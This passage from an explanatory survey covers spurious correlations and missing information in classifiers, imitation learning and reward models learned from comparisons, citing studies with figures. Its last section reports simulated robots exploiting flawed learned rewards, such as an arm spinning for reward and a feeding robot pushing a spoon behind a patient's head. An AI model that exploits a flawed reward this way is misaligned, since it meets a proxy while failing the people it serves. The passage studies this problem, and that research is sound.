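IRM has the weakest record of the three. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tested it on another coloured-digit task and found it no better than standard training, although a classifier given only grey digits worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that the practical version of IRM failed on variants of the original test, most clearly when colour was the stable feature and the digit was not. *Context is Environment* (Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the field and concluded that no method for generalising to new environments had convincingly beaten standard training across the usual benchmarks.

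Last-layer retraining has done better, and *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) calls it the state of the art for performance in the worst group. But much of its success comes from the data used for retraining. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), Hill, LaBonte and colleagues investigated reports that it helped even when those data were as unbalanced as the original training set. They varied the ratio of rare to common groups in both sets while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining helped significantly only when the retraining set was better balanced than the original. Some methods that seemed to work without balanced data had balanced them indirectly, for example by giving more weight to images that the original classifier got wrong.

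Someone therefore still has to know which cue is misleading, or find a good substitute for that knowledge. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that, among the methods it compares, even those that train without group labels use them to choose the final model. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) proposes a way to find the groups automatically, but five of its eight comparison methods need group labels for training or validation.

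Correcting for one shift may not protect against another. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed which kinds of images made up the rare group in the CelebA test. One existing method had been slightly ahead on the original test, but its worst-group accuracy dropped by about 34.7% after the change. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to medical data and found that it could improve worst-group accuracy but left the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations.

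### Shorts, ice cream and sunshine

All three remedies assume that the right feature is in the input. Suppose instead that a learner has to predict whether people will buy ice cream and sees only whether they are wearing shorts. Of the people in shorts, 90% buy ice cream when it is sunny and 25% when it is cloudy. The shorts themselves make no difference, because the weather determines both what people wear and what they buy. If s is the share of shorts-wearers whom the learner meets in sunny weather, then

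$$P(\text{ice cream} \mid \text{shorts}) = 0.9\,s + 0.25\,(1 - s)$$

In a sunny town where s is 0.9, 83.5% of people in shorts buy ice cream. In a cloudy town where s is 0.2, 38% do. A learner trained on equal numbers of shorts-wearers from both towns estimates 61%, which is wrong in both. More records from the same towns would not fix this, and records from other towns would only move the estimate up or down. Including the town where the learner will be used does not solve the problem either, because the other towns' records still affect the estimate. The estimate would be right only in a town with the same mix of weather as the training data.

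The table shows how often the best yes-or-no prediction for people in shorts would be correct.

| What the learner knows | Sunny town | Cloudy town |
|---|---|---|
| Shorts only, data from both towns combined | 83.5% | 38% |
| Shorts and the town | 83.5% | 62% |
| Shorts and the day's weather | 88.5% | 78% |

Recording the town helps because the learner can then predict "no" in the cloudy town. Further training on data from only the cloudy town would have the same effect, but the learner would need retraining whenever it was moved to another town or the climate changed. Within a town, the learner can separate likely buyers from unlikely ones only if it has the day's weather.

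The remedies for shortcuts cannot supply the missing information about the weather. IRM finds no stable relationship, since shorts predict ice cream differently in the two towns. Ignoring shorts doesn't help, because people in the sunny town also buy more ice cream overall. Group DRO, applied only to people in shorts with the towns as groups, predicts a probability of 50% in both towns, because any other value increases the loss in one of them. Retraining the last layer doesn't help either if the earlier layers received no information about the weather.

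Randomising the misleading cue would help only as much as it did with the citations. If researchers handed out shorts at random, the data would show that wearing shorts doesn't make people buy ice cream, but the learner would still have no information about today's weather.

### Could a larger model work out the weather?

Some researchers expect larger models trained on more data to stop making such errors. Training a model to predict data well is equivalent to training it to compress them, since predictable data take fewer bits to record. On this view, the shallow pattern "shorts mean ice cream" compresses the data less well than the real explanation, so these models will eventually discard it.

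The two towns show when this could work. Recording whether each person in shorts buys ice cream takes an average of 0.97 bits with the combined 61% estimate, 0.80 bits with a separate estimate for each town, and 0.62 bits with a separate estimate for each kind of weather. Training therefore favours a model that can infer the weather from its input, and a larger model may be better at this. But if the input records only that the person is wearing shorts, no model can get below 0.97 bits, however large it is. The link between shorts and ice cream then gives the best compression available, so training does not push the model to discard it.

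A language model's training text may also include the fact that sunshine makes people wear shorts and buy ice cream. The model could then correctly predict that giving away shorts will not sell more ice cream, even though nobody ran the experiment for it. But it could not infer from this general knowledge whether the sun is out today.

A learner might find that out from context. If it sees many people in the street, most of them in shorts, it can infer that the weather is probably sunny. Gupta and colleagues built a classifier that uses context in this way, receiving other unlabelled images from the same environment before it labels an image. They prove that without context, the ideal version of their method makes the same predictions as a model trained on the combined data, which for the two towns means 61%.

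A test of the method on handwritten characters treated each writer as an environment. Accuracy on new writers was 78.7% without context, slightly below the 79.3% of standard training. It rose to 87.2% with 25 other characters by the same writer as context, and to 87.8% with 100. When the training contexts mixed characters by different writers, accuracy with 100 examples was only 80.9%, so most of the gain depended on learning to use one writer's handwriting as a clue.

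On another test, which involved detecting tumours in images from different hospitals, the method reached 92.0% without any context, against 68.6% for standard training. Adding 100 images from the new hospital as context lowered this to 90.8%, so the large improvement over standard training didn't come from inferring anything about the new hospital.

*Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues, 2023) proved that context can improve predictions only if two conditions hold. The other examples must provide information about the environment that the single input does not, and the environment must affect what the label is likely to be once the input is known. If people wore shorts equally often in sun and cloud, watching a thousand of them would reveal nothing about the weather, so the first condition would fail.

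Both conditions can fail in practice. In a collection of pictures in different artistic styles, Müller and colleagues found that a single picture almost always revealed its style, so extra pictures did not help. In a collection of office and household objects, extra pictures helped to identify the source, but knowing the source did not improve object recognition.

Inferring the environment is also not enough if the learner has never seen one like it. Müller and colleagues trained a model to predict bicycle rentals from weather data for every season except winter. Its mean squared error was 2.09 in the seasons it knew and 5.7 in winter, only slightly better than the 6.08 of a model without context. But with context it could recognise winter as new every time, which it could not do from a single example. For the coloured digits, they used this ability to detect new environments to switch between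 two classifiers, one that relied on colour and one that they assumed already ignored it. The combination was right 84.1% of the time in familiar environments and 73.1% in the one where the colours were reversed, whereas the colour-based classifier alone fell from 84.6% to 10.2%.

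## What goes wrong when a system imitates an expert?

A driver's actions affect nearly everything the driver sees a moment later, whereas an image classifier's answers have no effect on the next photograph it receives. A system that learns to drive by imitation can therefore mistake an effect of the expert's actions for their cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a hypothetical example in which two identical neural networks learn from the same recordings of a human driver. One network receives a picture of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both networks learn to predict the driver's recorded actions, but only the one with the covered dashboard drives well, because the other has learned to brake when the light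 is on.

Such a rule can fit the recordings closely and still fail when the car drives. Suppose there are 20 frames per second, the driver alternates between one second of braking and one second without, and the light is on in each frame if the driver was braking in the frame before. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong only when the driver starts or stops braking, which is one frame in 20, so it predicts 95% of the driver's actions. At 200 frames per second, it would predict 99.5%. But at either frame rate, a car that follows this rule never brakes, because the light is off at the start and only braking can turn it on.

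The pedestrian the driver braked for is visible in both pictures, so the network had the information it needed. Its error came from a spurious correlation, and a strong sign of this is that extra input made the network perform worse.

### One input too many

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in five standard control tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained an expert by reinforcement learning, recorded what it did, and trained two imitators on the same recordings. One imitator also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or, in the games, as a small symbol drawn on the screen. The other received random noise in place of the extra number or, in the games, the unaltered images.

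Both imitators, one that saw the previous action and one that didn't, predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out recordings. The reward of the imitator that didn't see the previous action approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. The other imitator needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the imitator that saw the previous action predicted the expert's moves more accurately but played worse.

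The researchers added this input on purpose, but designers of driving systems often add something similar because they expect it to help. A record of the last few seconds contains useful information, such as how fast other cars are moving, but it also shows what the driver has just done. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the realistic traffic of Grand Theft Auto V. An imitator that received its car's recent positions had a lower prediction error on held-out driving than one that did not. When the two drove, the first covered little more than half as much distance as the second and had nearly twice as many collisions, 6.5 against 3.4 on average, although these counts varied widely.

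### Testing which inputs matter

In MountainCar, a standard statistical test on the recordings would not single out the misleading input. The test checks whether an input still helps to predict the expert's action once the previous state and action are known, and it would reject every input. The two inputs that the expert used shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with its action, and the misleading one shared 0.65. Given the previous state and action, all three figures fell below 0.03. Under the laws of motion, the previous state and action determine the car's present position and speed, so these inputs add almost no new information, even though the expert relies on them.

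De Haan and colleagues therefore turned to intervention. If the input consists of n numbers, and the expert uses some of them and ignores the rest, there are 2ⁿ possibilities. The researchers trained a single network to imitate the expert from any subset of the inputs, by hiding a random selection at each training step and telling the network which ones they had hidden. They then compared subsets in one of two ways:

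- They let the network act with a given subset and recorded the total reward for the episode.
- They asked the expert what to do in situations where different subsets led to very different actions, and checked which subsets agreed with the answers.

Even after the researchers compressed each Pong image to 30 numbers, there were about a billion subsets, and trying them all would take too long. Instead, they gave each input a weight, fitted the weights so that the sum of a subset's weights predicted how well it would do, and used these predictions to choose which subsets to evaluate next.

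In MountainCar and Hopper, the first method found the right inputs within tens of episodes and performed nearly as well as the imitator whose inputs never included the previous action. Two established methods needed much more interaction. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy to make its behaviour hard for a second network to distinguish from the expert's, took about 1,500 episodes to do as well in Hopper. DAgger, in which the expert labels the situations that the imitator gets into, needed hundreds of labels in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper.

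The Atari results were more mixed. Choosing inputs by reward removed the disadvantage entirely in Pong and UpNDown and partly in Enduro, but asking the expert did not help. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for the reward. To check what the method had learned about Pong, they randomised the parts of the image representation that it had classed as irrelevant. The symbol for the previous action changed, while the ball and paddles stayed where they were.

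The method works best when each input number stands for one thing. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's three inputs so that each number contained some of all three, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with the first method and from −140 to −165 with the second. The method also requires rewards or further answers from the expert, which the demonstrations do not provide.

Later methods need less. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the previous action is the misleading input, so its imitator can learn entirely from recordings. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) rely on being able to choose the state in which each episode starts. No earlier action has influenced that state, so earlier actions cannot explain a link between an input and the expert's first action.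 They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never discards an input on which the expert's actions depend. They applied it to two simple tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching for a target with an arm.

### Does the mistake fade with scale?

Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, report that ordinary behaviour cloning becomes less prone to this confusion as networks and datasets grow. They began with a small version of the braking problem. The network receives two yes-or-no inputs, one for an obstacle ahead and one for the brake light, along with three inputs of random noise. The right rule is to brake whenever there is an obstacle. To measure how well a network has learned this, they compare two situations:

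$$c = \log p(\text{brake} \mid \text{obstacle, light off}) - \log p(\text{brake} \mid \text{no obstacle, light on})$$

A network that gives both inputs equal weight scores 0. One that brakes with probability 0.9 in the first situation and 0.1 in the second scores about 2.2, and a perfect network would score infinity. A linear network made no progress in training, although a linear rule would solve the problem. All the networks with additional, nonlinear layers approached the right rule, and deeper ones did so faster.

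The researchers then trained models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters to play 3D video games from recordings of people. The full dataset had about 500 million frames, or 7,000 hours of play, and some models received as little as 6% of it. Each model's input was the screen and the player's past keyboard and mouse actions. At 20 frames per second, the next action is usually the same as the previous one, so a model can predict well by copying the previous one.

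To measure how much a model relied on the screen, Yue and colleagues replaced some frames with frames from other scenes in the same game, left the past actions alone, and recorded how much the model's predictions changed. This score generally rose with model size and the amount of data, but with the smallest dataset, of 30 million frames, larger models did not reliably score higher.

The score shows that larger models rely more on the picture, but it doesn't measure whether they rely on the right part of it, and the picture can include misleading cues such as a brake light on a dashboard. The score also kept rising after models had begun to overfit, so a higher score doesn't always go with better predictions on new recordings. Using past actions isn't always wrong, either. Models that received them held keys down for several frames, as people do, and their play looked more human.

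In the toy problem, every new obstacle produces a frame in which the driver brakes while the light is off, so more data provide more evidence against the wrong rule. In the same way, more examples corrected the false weight on headings when clarity was among the inputs. If the camera did not capture obstacles, the light would be the best predictor of braking, and a deeper network could not learn a better rule.

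### When the expert sees more than the imitator

Some imitators lack information that the expert used. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) considers a system that learns to drive from drone recordings of a motorway. The drone records the cars' positions and speeds, but from above it cannot see the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver also uses.

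In a simple version, every variable is 0 or 1. The right action is 1 if the traffic variable and the tail light have the same value, and 0 otherwise. The expert always chooses correctly and earns a reward of 1. The tail light is on half the time regardless of the traffic, so in the recordings the expert chooses each action half the time for each value of the traffic variable. An imitator that reproduces these frequencies exactly earns 0.5 on average, and no other rule based on the traffic alone does better.

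Imitation can still succeed when the expert sees more, provided that the extra information has no separate influence on the reward. Zhang and colleagues turn this idea into a test on a causal diagram. The test first deletes all the arrows that leave the expert's action. Whatever still connects the action with the reward can't be an effect of the action, so it must come from shared causes. The imitator then needs a set of inputs Z that blocks every remaining path between the action X and the reward Y:

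$$(Y \perp X \mid Z) \quad \text{in the diagram without arrows out of } X$$

Two rules determine whether a set of inputs blocks a path. If the path runs through a common cause or an intermediate step, holding that variable fixed blocks it. If the path runs through a common effect, which researchers call a collider, it is already blocked, and holding the collider fixed opens it. For example, suppose that restaurants stay in business if they have good food or a good location, and that the two are unrelated. Looking only at the restaurants that survive creates a correlation, because those with bad food will tend to have good locations.

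If a suitable set Z exists, the imitator should choose each action as often as the expert did for the same values of Z. Any other influences on the expert then affect the reward only through the action, so choosing actions at random with the right frequencies produces the same rewards as the expert's own choices. Zhang and colleagues call this condition the π-backdoor criterion and prove that it is necessary and sufficient for imitation to succeed in every world that fits the diagram.

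The motorway example fails the test because the drone can't record the tail light, which affects both the driver's action and how good that action is. If the light influenced the driver but made no difference to which action was best, the positions and speeds would be enough.

The collider rule means that adding an input can also make an imitator fail when it would otherwise succeed. In another version of the motorway example, the tail light no longer affects the reward directly, and the drone also records whether a car in the left lane is braking. The left car responds to both the tail light and the weather, and the weather affects the reward. Holding the left car's braking fixed therefore makes the expert's action correlate with the weather. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between each imitator's distribution of rewards and the expert's. It was 0.0018 for an imitator that used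 only the speed of the car in front, and 0.2937 for one that also used the left car's braking.

Imitation can still work in some cases that fail the test. The recordings may include a variable that carries all of the action's influence on the reward. If the action's effect on that variable can also be determined from the data, an imitator can try to reproduce the variable's distribution instead of the expert's choices. In an experiment with images of handwritten digits, this method's distance from the expert's rewards was 0.0634, against 0.1900 for ordinary cloning. Both the test and this method require someone to draw the correct causal diagram first.

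### Airline prices with hidden costs

Shao and colleagues do not need a full diagram, but they make stronger assumptions about the form of the hidden influences. In their airline example, the dataset lacks not only the season, which the staff considered when they set profit margins, but also the operating costs, which the staff did not yet know and which later raise or lower the final price. In general, the recorded action is

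$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u_t) + \varepsilon_t$$

where s is the recorded state, u is a variable that only the expert sees, π_E is the expert's policy, and ε is noise hidden from both expert and imitator, with an average of zero.

The imitator can't observe u, but past states and actions may contain clues about it. If h_t stands for everything recorded up to the present state, the best available target is the expert's average intended action given that history:

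$$\pi_h(h_t) = \mathbb{E}[\pi_E(s_t, u_t) \mid h_t]$$

Behaviour cloning learns something else. It predicts the recorded action, whose average given the history is

$$\mathbb{E}[a_t \mid h_t] = \pi_h(h_t) + \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_t \mid h_t]$$

The last term is nonzero because the history contains information about the noise. High costs reduce profits, which are part of the recorded state, and costs that are high today were often high yesterday. The imitator therefore learns to predict the noise along with the expert's decision, and more recordings only make it better at this.

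To remove the noise term, Shao and colleagues assume that noise at one moment is independent of noise k or more steps earlier. They then average over everything that could have followed the history up to k steps ago. That old history contains no information about today's noise, so the noise averages out, and the right policy must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[a_t - \pi_h(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}] = \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_t \mid h_{t-k}] = 0$$

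Economists call a variable an instrument if it helps predict the present state but is unrelated to the present noise. Researchers can use it to learn how the expert responds to changes in the state that the noise did not cause.

To see the difference, suppose, ignoring the season, that staff raise their margin by 0.5 for each unit of profit above normal. Profit is d − c, where d is the part predictable from old records, c is the current change in costs, and the two are independent with equal variance. The recorded price, measured from its normal level, is the margin plus the change in costs, or 0.5(d − c) + c. An imitator given only current profit finds no correlation between profit and price, because the effect of costs exactly cancels the effect of the staff's rule. It therefore infers that the staff ignore profit. An imitator also given d can work out the costs and predict every recorded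 price perfectly. But when it sets prices itself, costs still change the final price as before, so it counts them twice.

The instrument gives the right answer because costs average out. When d is one unit higher, profit is one unit higher on average and the price is 0.5 higher. The ratio of these two changes is the staff's actual rule.

Shao and colleagues' algorithm does this in two stages. It first fits a model that uses the records up to k steps ago to generate likely continuations up to the present. It then trains the policy on these generated histories, because the real ones share their noise with the recorded actions. The researchers also prove a limit on how much total reward the imitator can lose compared with the expert over T steps:

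$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat{\pi}) \le T^2\,(c\,\eta\,\nu_k + 2\delta)$$

The product cην_k comes from errors in removing the noise. η measures how far the learned policy is from satisfying the condition above, and c measures how much a change in the intended action alters the distribution of noisy actions. The factor ν_k is larger when the old history predicts the present poorly, so it grows with k. The term 2δ comes from the variable that only the expert sees, and δ measures how much about that variable cannot be inferred from the history. More demonstrations of the same kind can reduce η but not δ. The factor T² means that an episode twice as long can lose four times as much reward, because one mistake can lead to others.

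Shao and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulation of ticket pricing with 40 recorded trajectories of 500 steps each. Seasonal demand changed over about 30 steps. They compared four imitators:

| Imitator | Infers demand from history | Corrects for costs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | no | no | close to random |
| Cloning with history | yes | no | close to random |
| Noise correction alone | no | yes | part of the expert's reward |
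| Shao and colleagues' algorithm | yes | yes | closest to the expert |

History alone did not help because it also contains information about the costs. Noise correction alone produced a sensible policy that treated every season as average. The combined method did best when the noise lasted one step. Its advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer, and at 20 steps it did about as well as noise correction alone, because records from 20 steps earlier reveal little about present demand. The combined method also did best with three simulated robots, which had to match a target speed that only the expert could see while hidden noise disturbed their movements.

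Choosing k is hard in practice because one cannot tell for certain from the data how long the noise lasts. When the true value was 10, the ticket-pricing imitator scored 0.62 with the right k, 0.55 with k = 8, 0.32 with k = 5 and 0.07 with k = 1, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the expert without noise. For one of the simulated robots, k could be set as low as 6 with little loss, but the score halved at k = 5. If k is set too high, the method is still valid but its instrument is weaker. The method also assumes that noise is added to the action, which Shao and colleagues consider unrealistic in much of healthcare.

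The dataset omits both the costs and the season, but only the season is missing information in the sense used here. The right margin depends on the season, so an imitator that cannot infer the season will set some margins wrongly however well it learns. The costs, which the staff ignored, do not affect the right margin. They are hidden noise, and their only harm is to create a spurious correlation between profits and prices, which the instrument removes without anyone having to find out what the costs were.

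This distinction also matters for the brake light. Shao and colleagues suggest treating the hazard that made the driver brake as hidden noise, because it affects both the brake and the light. That describes the correlation, but the driver responds to the hazard, while the airline staff ignore costs. An imitator that cannot see the hazard lacks information it needs, and correcting for noise will not supply it.

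### A compass in the wind

A single sensor can involve both spurious correlation and missing information. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, a simulated four-legged robot called an ant must find its way through a windy maze. Unlike the expert, the imitator does not know which way the ant is facing, but it has a compass that the wind disturbs. Neither observes the wind, which also affects how hard it is to reach the goal.

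The compass is a collider, because its reading depends on both the ant's orientation and the wind. An imitator that uses it connects the expert's movements to the wind. Because of the wind during the demonstrations, it may learn to turn right when the needle points east, and it then steers into walls when the wind changes. Under the backdoor criterion, the imitator should therefore drop the compass and keep the ant's position, joint angles, speeds and recent actions. Applying the criterion to a whole episode of a thousand steps or more would be impractical, so the researchers apply it to a short window and reuse the result at every step. Windows of one to ten steps worked best.

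They tested four learning methods with and without the compass. Besides behaviour cloning and GAIL, they used SQIL, which rewards the learner for the expert's recorded steps but not for its own, and IQ-Learn, which infers the values that would explain the expert's choices. They also tested a humanoid robot in mazes with hidden earth tremors. Its misleading input was a vibration sensor, which replaced information about how its body was moving. Each cell of the table gives the success rate in per cent, first without the misleading sensor and then with it.

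| Method | Ant, medium maze | Ant, large maze | Humanoid, medium maze | Humanoid, large maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 77.9 / 0.0 | 39.8 / 0.0 | 10.4 / 5.4 | 8.0 / 5.0 |
| GAIL | 74.1 / 0.0 | 7.3 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| SQIL | 90.7 / 0.0 | 45.0 / 0.0 | 24.7 / 0.1 | 8.0 / 0.0 |
| IQ-Learn | 84.3 / 0.0 | 58.9 / 0.0 | 19.1 / 2.4 | 3.0 / 0.0 |
| Expert | 87.6 | 55.9 | 33.8 | 7.0 |

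Every ant failed in every trial with the compass, but without it the best imitators did slightly better than the expert. The humanoid results show the same pattern, though in the large maze even the expert rarely succeeded and the differences are small. Removing the compass was not enough on its own. Behaviour cloning and GAIL did much worse in the large ant maze than in the medium one, and the ant trained by cloning drifted from the expert's path into places the demonstrations did not cover.

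The researchers could not have discovered the problem from the training results. GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn did about as well with the compass as without it as long as the wind followed the same pattern as in the demonstrations, and the difference appeared only when that pattern changed.

The paper explains why with an example that can be worked out exactly. A robot chooses between an exposed route, which succeeds only in calm weather, and a sheltered route, which succeeds three times in four in any weather. During the demonstrations the wind blows a quarter of the time, so both routes are equally good on average. The expert takes whichever route the robot is facing, which is the sheltered one two times in three. The compass shows which route the robot is facing, but gives the opposite reading when the wind blows.

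The compass predicts the expert's choice 75% of the time, while always guessing the sheltered route is right 67% of the time. But a robot that follows the compass reaches the goal in 69% of attempts, compared with 75% for the expert. If the wind starts to blow three quarters of the time, the robot's success rate falls to 40% and the expert's to 58%. An imitator that ignores the compass and takes the sheltered route two times in three matches the expert's success rate in both conditions.

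Giving some demonstrations more weight, as group DRO does with images, would not help. The paper proves that following the compass best predicts the expert's choice at every reading, so changing the weights of the readings does not change the best prediction.

After dropping the compass, the imitator still has no information about which way it is facing. This does no harm in the route example, because the direction the expert faced had no bearing on which route was better. Suppose the expert could also feel the wind, and took the exposed route only in calm weather. If it were windy a quarter of the time, the expert would succeed in 94% of attempts. An imitator that could not feel the wind would succeed in 75%, whichever route it chose, and dropping inputs could not raise its success rate to the expert's.

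The maze lies between these two cases. Orientation matters because the same leg movements take the ant in different directions depending on which way it faces, but its position and recent movements give some indication of its orientation. None of the imitators received the true orientation, so the experiment does not show how much it would have helped. In the route example, an imitator with a wind gauge could recover the true orientation by reversing the compass reading whenever the wind was blowing.

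## Do rewards learned from comparisons show both faults?

The ant with the compass learned by copying an expert's movements. A robot can also learn what people want from comparisons between finished attempts, then use reinforcement learning to work out its own movements. Tien and colleagues drew separate causal diagrams for nuisance features and hidden features, and tested both situations on simulated robots.

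They used three tasks. In Reacher, an arm with two joints has to bring its fingertip to a target. In the other two, a robot helps a person with a disability, in a simulator that Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Assistive Gym*. A feeding robot brings a spoon of small spheres, which represent food, to a patient's mouth. It earns reward for moving the spoon closer and getting food into the mouth, and loses reward for spilling. A scratching robot has to rub an itchy spot on a person's arm with a small tool, pressing with less than 10 newtons.

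The researchers labeled the comparisons using the true reward instead of human judgments. They trained an expert on that reward, then added varying amounts of noise to its actions to produce better and worse runs. The largest dataset contained all 52,326 possible pairs of only 324 runs. If the labels contain no mistakes, a single ranking of those runs determines every label, so the number of comparisons makes the data look more varied than they are.

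### Accurate rewards and failing robots

At first, the reward model's inputs included everything the true reward depends on. The table shows how many held-out pairs the model ranked correctly when trained on the largest dataset, and how often policies succeeded when trained on the learned reward or the true one.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success, 780 comparisons | Success, 7,140 comparisons | Success, 52,326 comparisons | Success, true reward |
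|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 5.7% | 43.7% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

More comparisons helped the feeding robot a good deal, but the other two hardly improved. Poor optimisation was not the cause, because in every case the learned reward scored the failing policy above the policy trained on the true reward. For feeding with the largest dataset, the failing policy scored 277 and the other scored 124.

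*CriticHack* (2026) found a similar problem in a reward model that judges robots from images. The model's overall scores hid its poor performance on the cases that optimisation amplified.

### A spinning arm and a spoon behind the head

The true reward in Reacher depends only on the distance to the target and the force the arm uses. The reward model's inputs also included the joint angles, the target's coordinates and each joint's turning speed. In the training runs, high speeds coincided with slightly higher rewards, so the reward model learned a small positive weight on speed.

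A small weight on a feature can matter a lot once a policy is free to change that feature. Suppose the learned reward falls by 1 for each unit of distance from the target and rises by 0.02 for each unit of speed. If speeds in the training data stay below 5, speed adds less than 0.1 to the reward there. An arm spinning at a speed of 100 gains 2, which offsets being two units away from the target. The actual reward model correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target, but ranked the folded arm higher once it was spinning.

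Removing the irrelevant inputs greatly improved the Reacher policy, which did worse the more of them the researchers left in. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose only slightly, so it barely reflected how much the change had helped.

The feeding robot made a different mistake. Let d be the spoon's position along a line through the mouth, with d = 0 at the mouth and positive values in front of the face. The true reward for closeness and the learned one were roughly

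$$r = -|d| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat{r} = -d$$

The true and learned values are equal whenever the spoon is in front of the face, as it was in all the successful runs. When the spoon is ten centimetres behind the mouth, the true value is −10 and the learned value is +10. The learned reward is therefore higher when the spoon is behind the patient's head than when it is in the patient's mouth, and the robot tried to push the spoon into the head and beyond.

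Removing irrelevant inputs did not help here, because the reward model had misused a relevant one, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. If the spoon never goes behind the head in the data, both formulas fit the comparisons equally well, and adding more runs in front of the face cannot show which is right. The data lack overlap, and fixing this requires some comparisons in which the spoon goes too far.

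### Hiding the food

In another test, Tien and colleagues removed the information about the food from the feeding robot's reward model. The simulated person judging the runs still labeled them using the true reward, which reflects exactly how much food reached the mouth.

| Reward used to train the policy | Success | True reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, food visible | 97.3% | 126.1 |
| Learned, food hidden | 4.0% | −120.8 |
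| True reward, food hidden from the policy | 99.0% | 128.9 |

The 97.3% is much higher than the 60.3% in the earlier table, although the reward model could see the food in both tests. Tien and colleagues do not explain the difference. But even compared with the 60.3%, hiding the food lowered success by more than 50 percentage points.

The last row shows that the policy did not need to observe the food to learn careful movements, because the true reward fell whenever the robot spilled. Spilling lowered the learned reward only if it also changed something the reward model could observe.

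This suggests a cheaper remedy than putting a food sensor on every robot. A sensor in the laboratory could supply the missing variable while the reward model and policy are learning, and the finished robot could work without it. That would not be enough if the robot had to respond when food fell for reasons unrelated to its movements, such as the patient knocking the spoon.

To find out what the reward model had learned instead, the researchers measured how much its output changed when each input changed slightly. When the food was hidden, the model gave more weight to one part of the distance between spoon and mouth. It also gave more weight to one of the robot's joint angles and two components of its actions, none of which matter to the true reward.

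This is the same effect as in the citations example. In the feeding runs, a spoon near the mouth usually meant that the patient had been fed, and certain arm movements were probably correlated with whether food spilled. The learned reward therefore assigned some of the food's value to the spoon's distance from the mouth, which already deserved some weight, and some to arm movements that deserved none.

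Hiding the food may not have removed all information about it. The inputs listed for this task include the spoon's orientation, which might help a reward model predict when food was likely to fall. If the model did receive that input, it still did not use it well.

### When all the parts are visible

Scratching is not a clear case of either fault. A successful scratch requires the tool to touch the right spot, to have moved more than a minimum distance since its last contact, and to press gently enough. The reward model's inputs included the tool's present and previous positions and the forces, which were enough to recognise a scratch. The model instead learned to reward two components of the robot's actions, and the robot turned the last section of its arm in a circle while trying to keep the tool near the itch.

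Larger datasets, larger networks, error-free comparisons and the removal of irrelevant inputs all failed to produce a robot that could scratch. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added a ready-made input called "scratched", which indicated whether the robot had just completed a proper scratch. The other inputs already contained this information.

A simplified version of the task shows what the model had to work out. Suppose the tool moves back and forth between positions 0 and 1, and the reward model adds up a weighted sum of its present position p and its previous position q:

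$$\hat{r} = a\,p + b\,q$$

At each step, one position is 0 and the other is 1, so the average reward is (a + b)/2. A tool resting at position 0.5 earns the same, so no choice of a and b can distinguish scratching from holding still. To distinguish them, the reward must depend on the size of the difference between the positions, regardless of direction. A neural network can represent such a rule, but the weights in the actual reward model stayed nearly constant throughout a run, when they should have changed with the situation.

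Tien and colleagues suspect that the model learned simpler correlations that held throughout a run instead of the right feature. That would make a spurious correlation part of the problem, but removing the irrelevant inputs did not make the model learn the right feature. Comparisons also do little to identify it, because each one covers a whole run and does not show when a scratch occurred. People can add a missing feature by hand only if they know which one is missing, though researchers have developed ways for people to teach a robot new features.

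### Mistaken judges and larger networks

Real people are less consistent than the true reward, so the researchers also simulated judges with four kinds of weakness. The judges

- chose the better run only with the probability given by the Bradley–Terry model;
- gave earlier moments less weight, so that a step 100 steps before the end counted about 37% as much as the last one;
- skipped pairs in which both runs were poor; or
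- gave the wrong answer for one pair in ten.

Policies became much worse while the reward models' test accuracy stayed high. With random choices or skipped pairs, accuracy was at least as high as with perfect comparisons. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on validation pairs led to worse policies than reward models that were trained on less data and reached 98.5%.

Skipping pairs of poor runs can do harm even though neither run is worth imitating, because a policy in training produces many poor runs and needs a reward that can tell them apart. *Position* (2026), a paper on robot reward models, argues that these models need more data on bad behaviour for this reason. Three recent models ranked 72–77% of pairs correctly in simple tasks such as picking up and placing an object, but did little better than chance in more complex ones. When shown videos of real robots failing, all three predicted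 rising rewards, even during the failure.

Tien and colleagues also compared learned rewards directly with the true reward, using a measure called EPIC. It first removes differences between two rewards that cannot affect which policy is best. It then calculates the correlation ρ between what remains and converts it to a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

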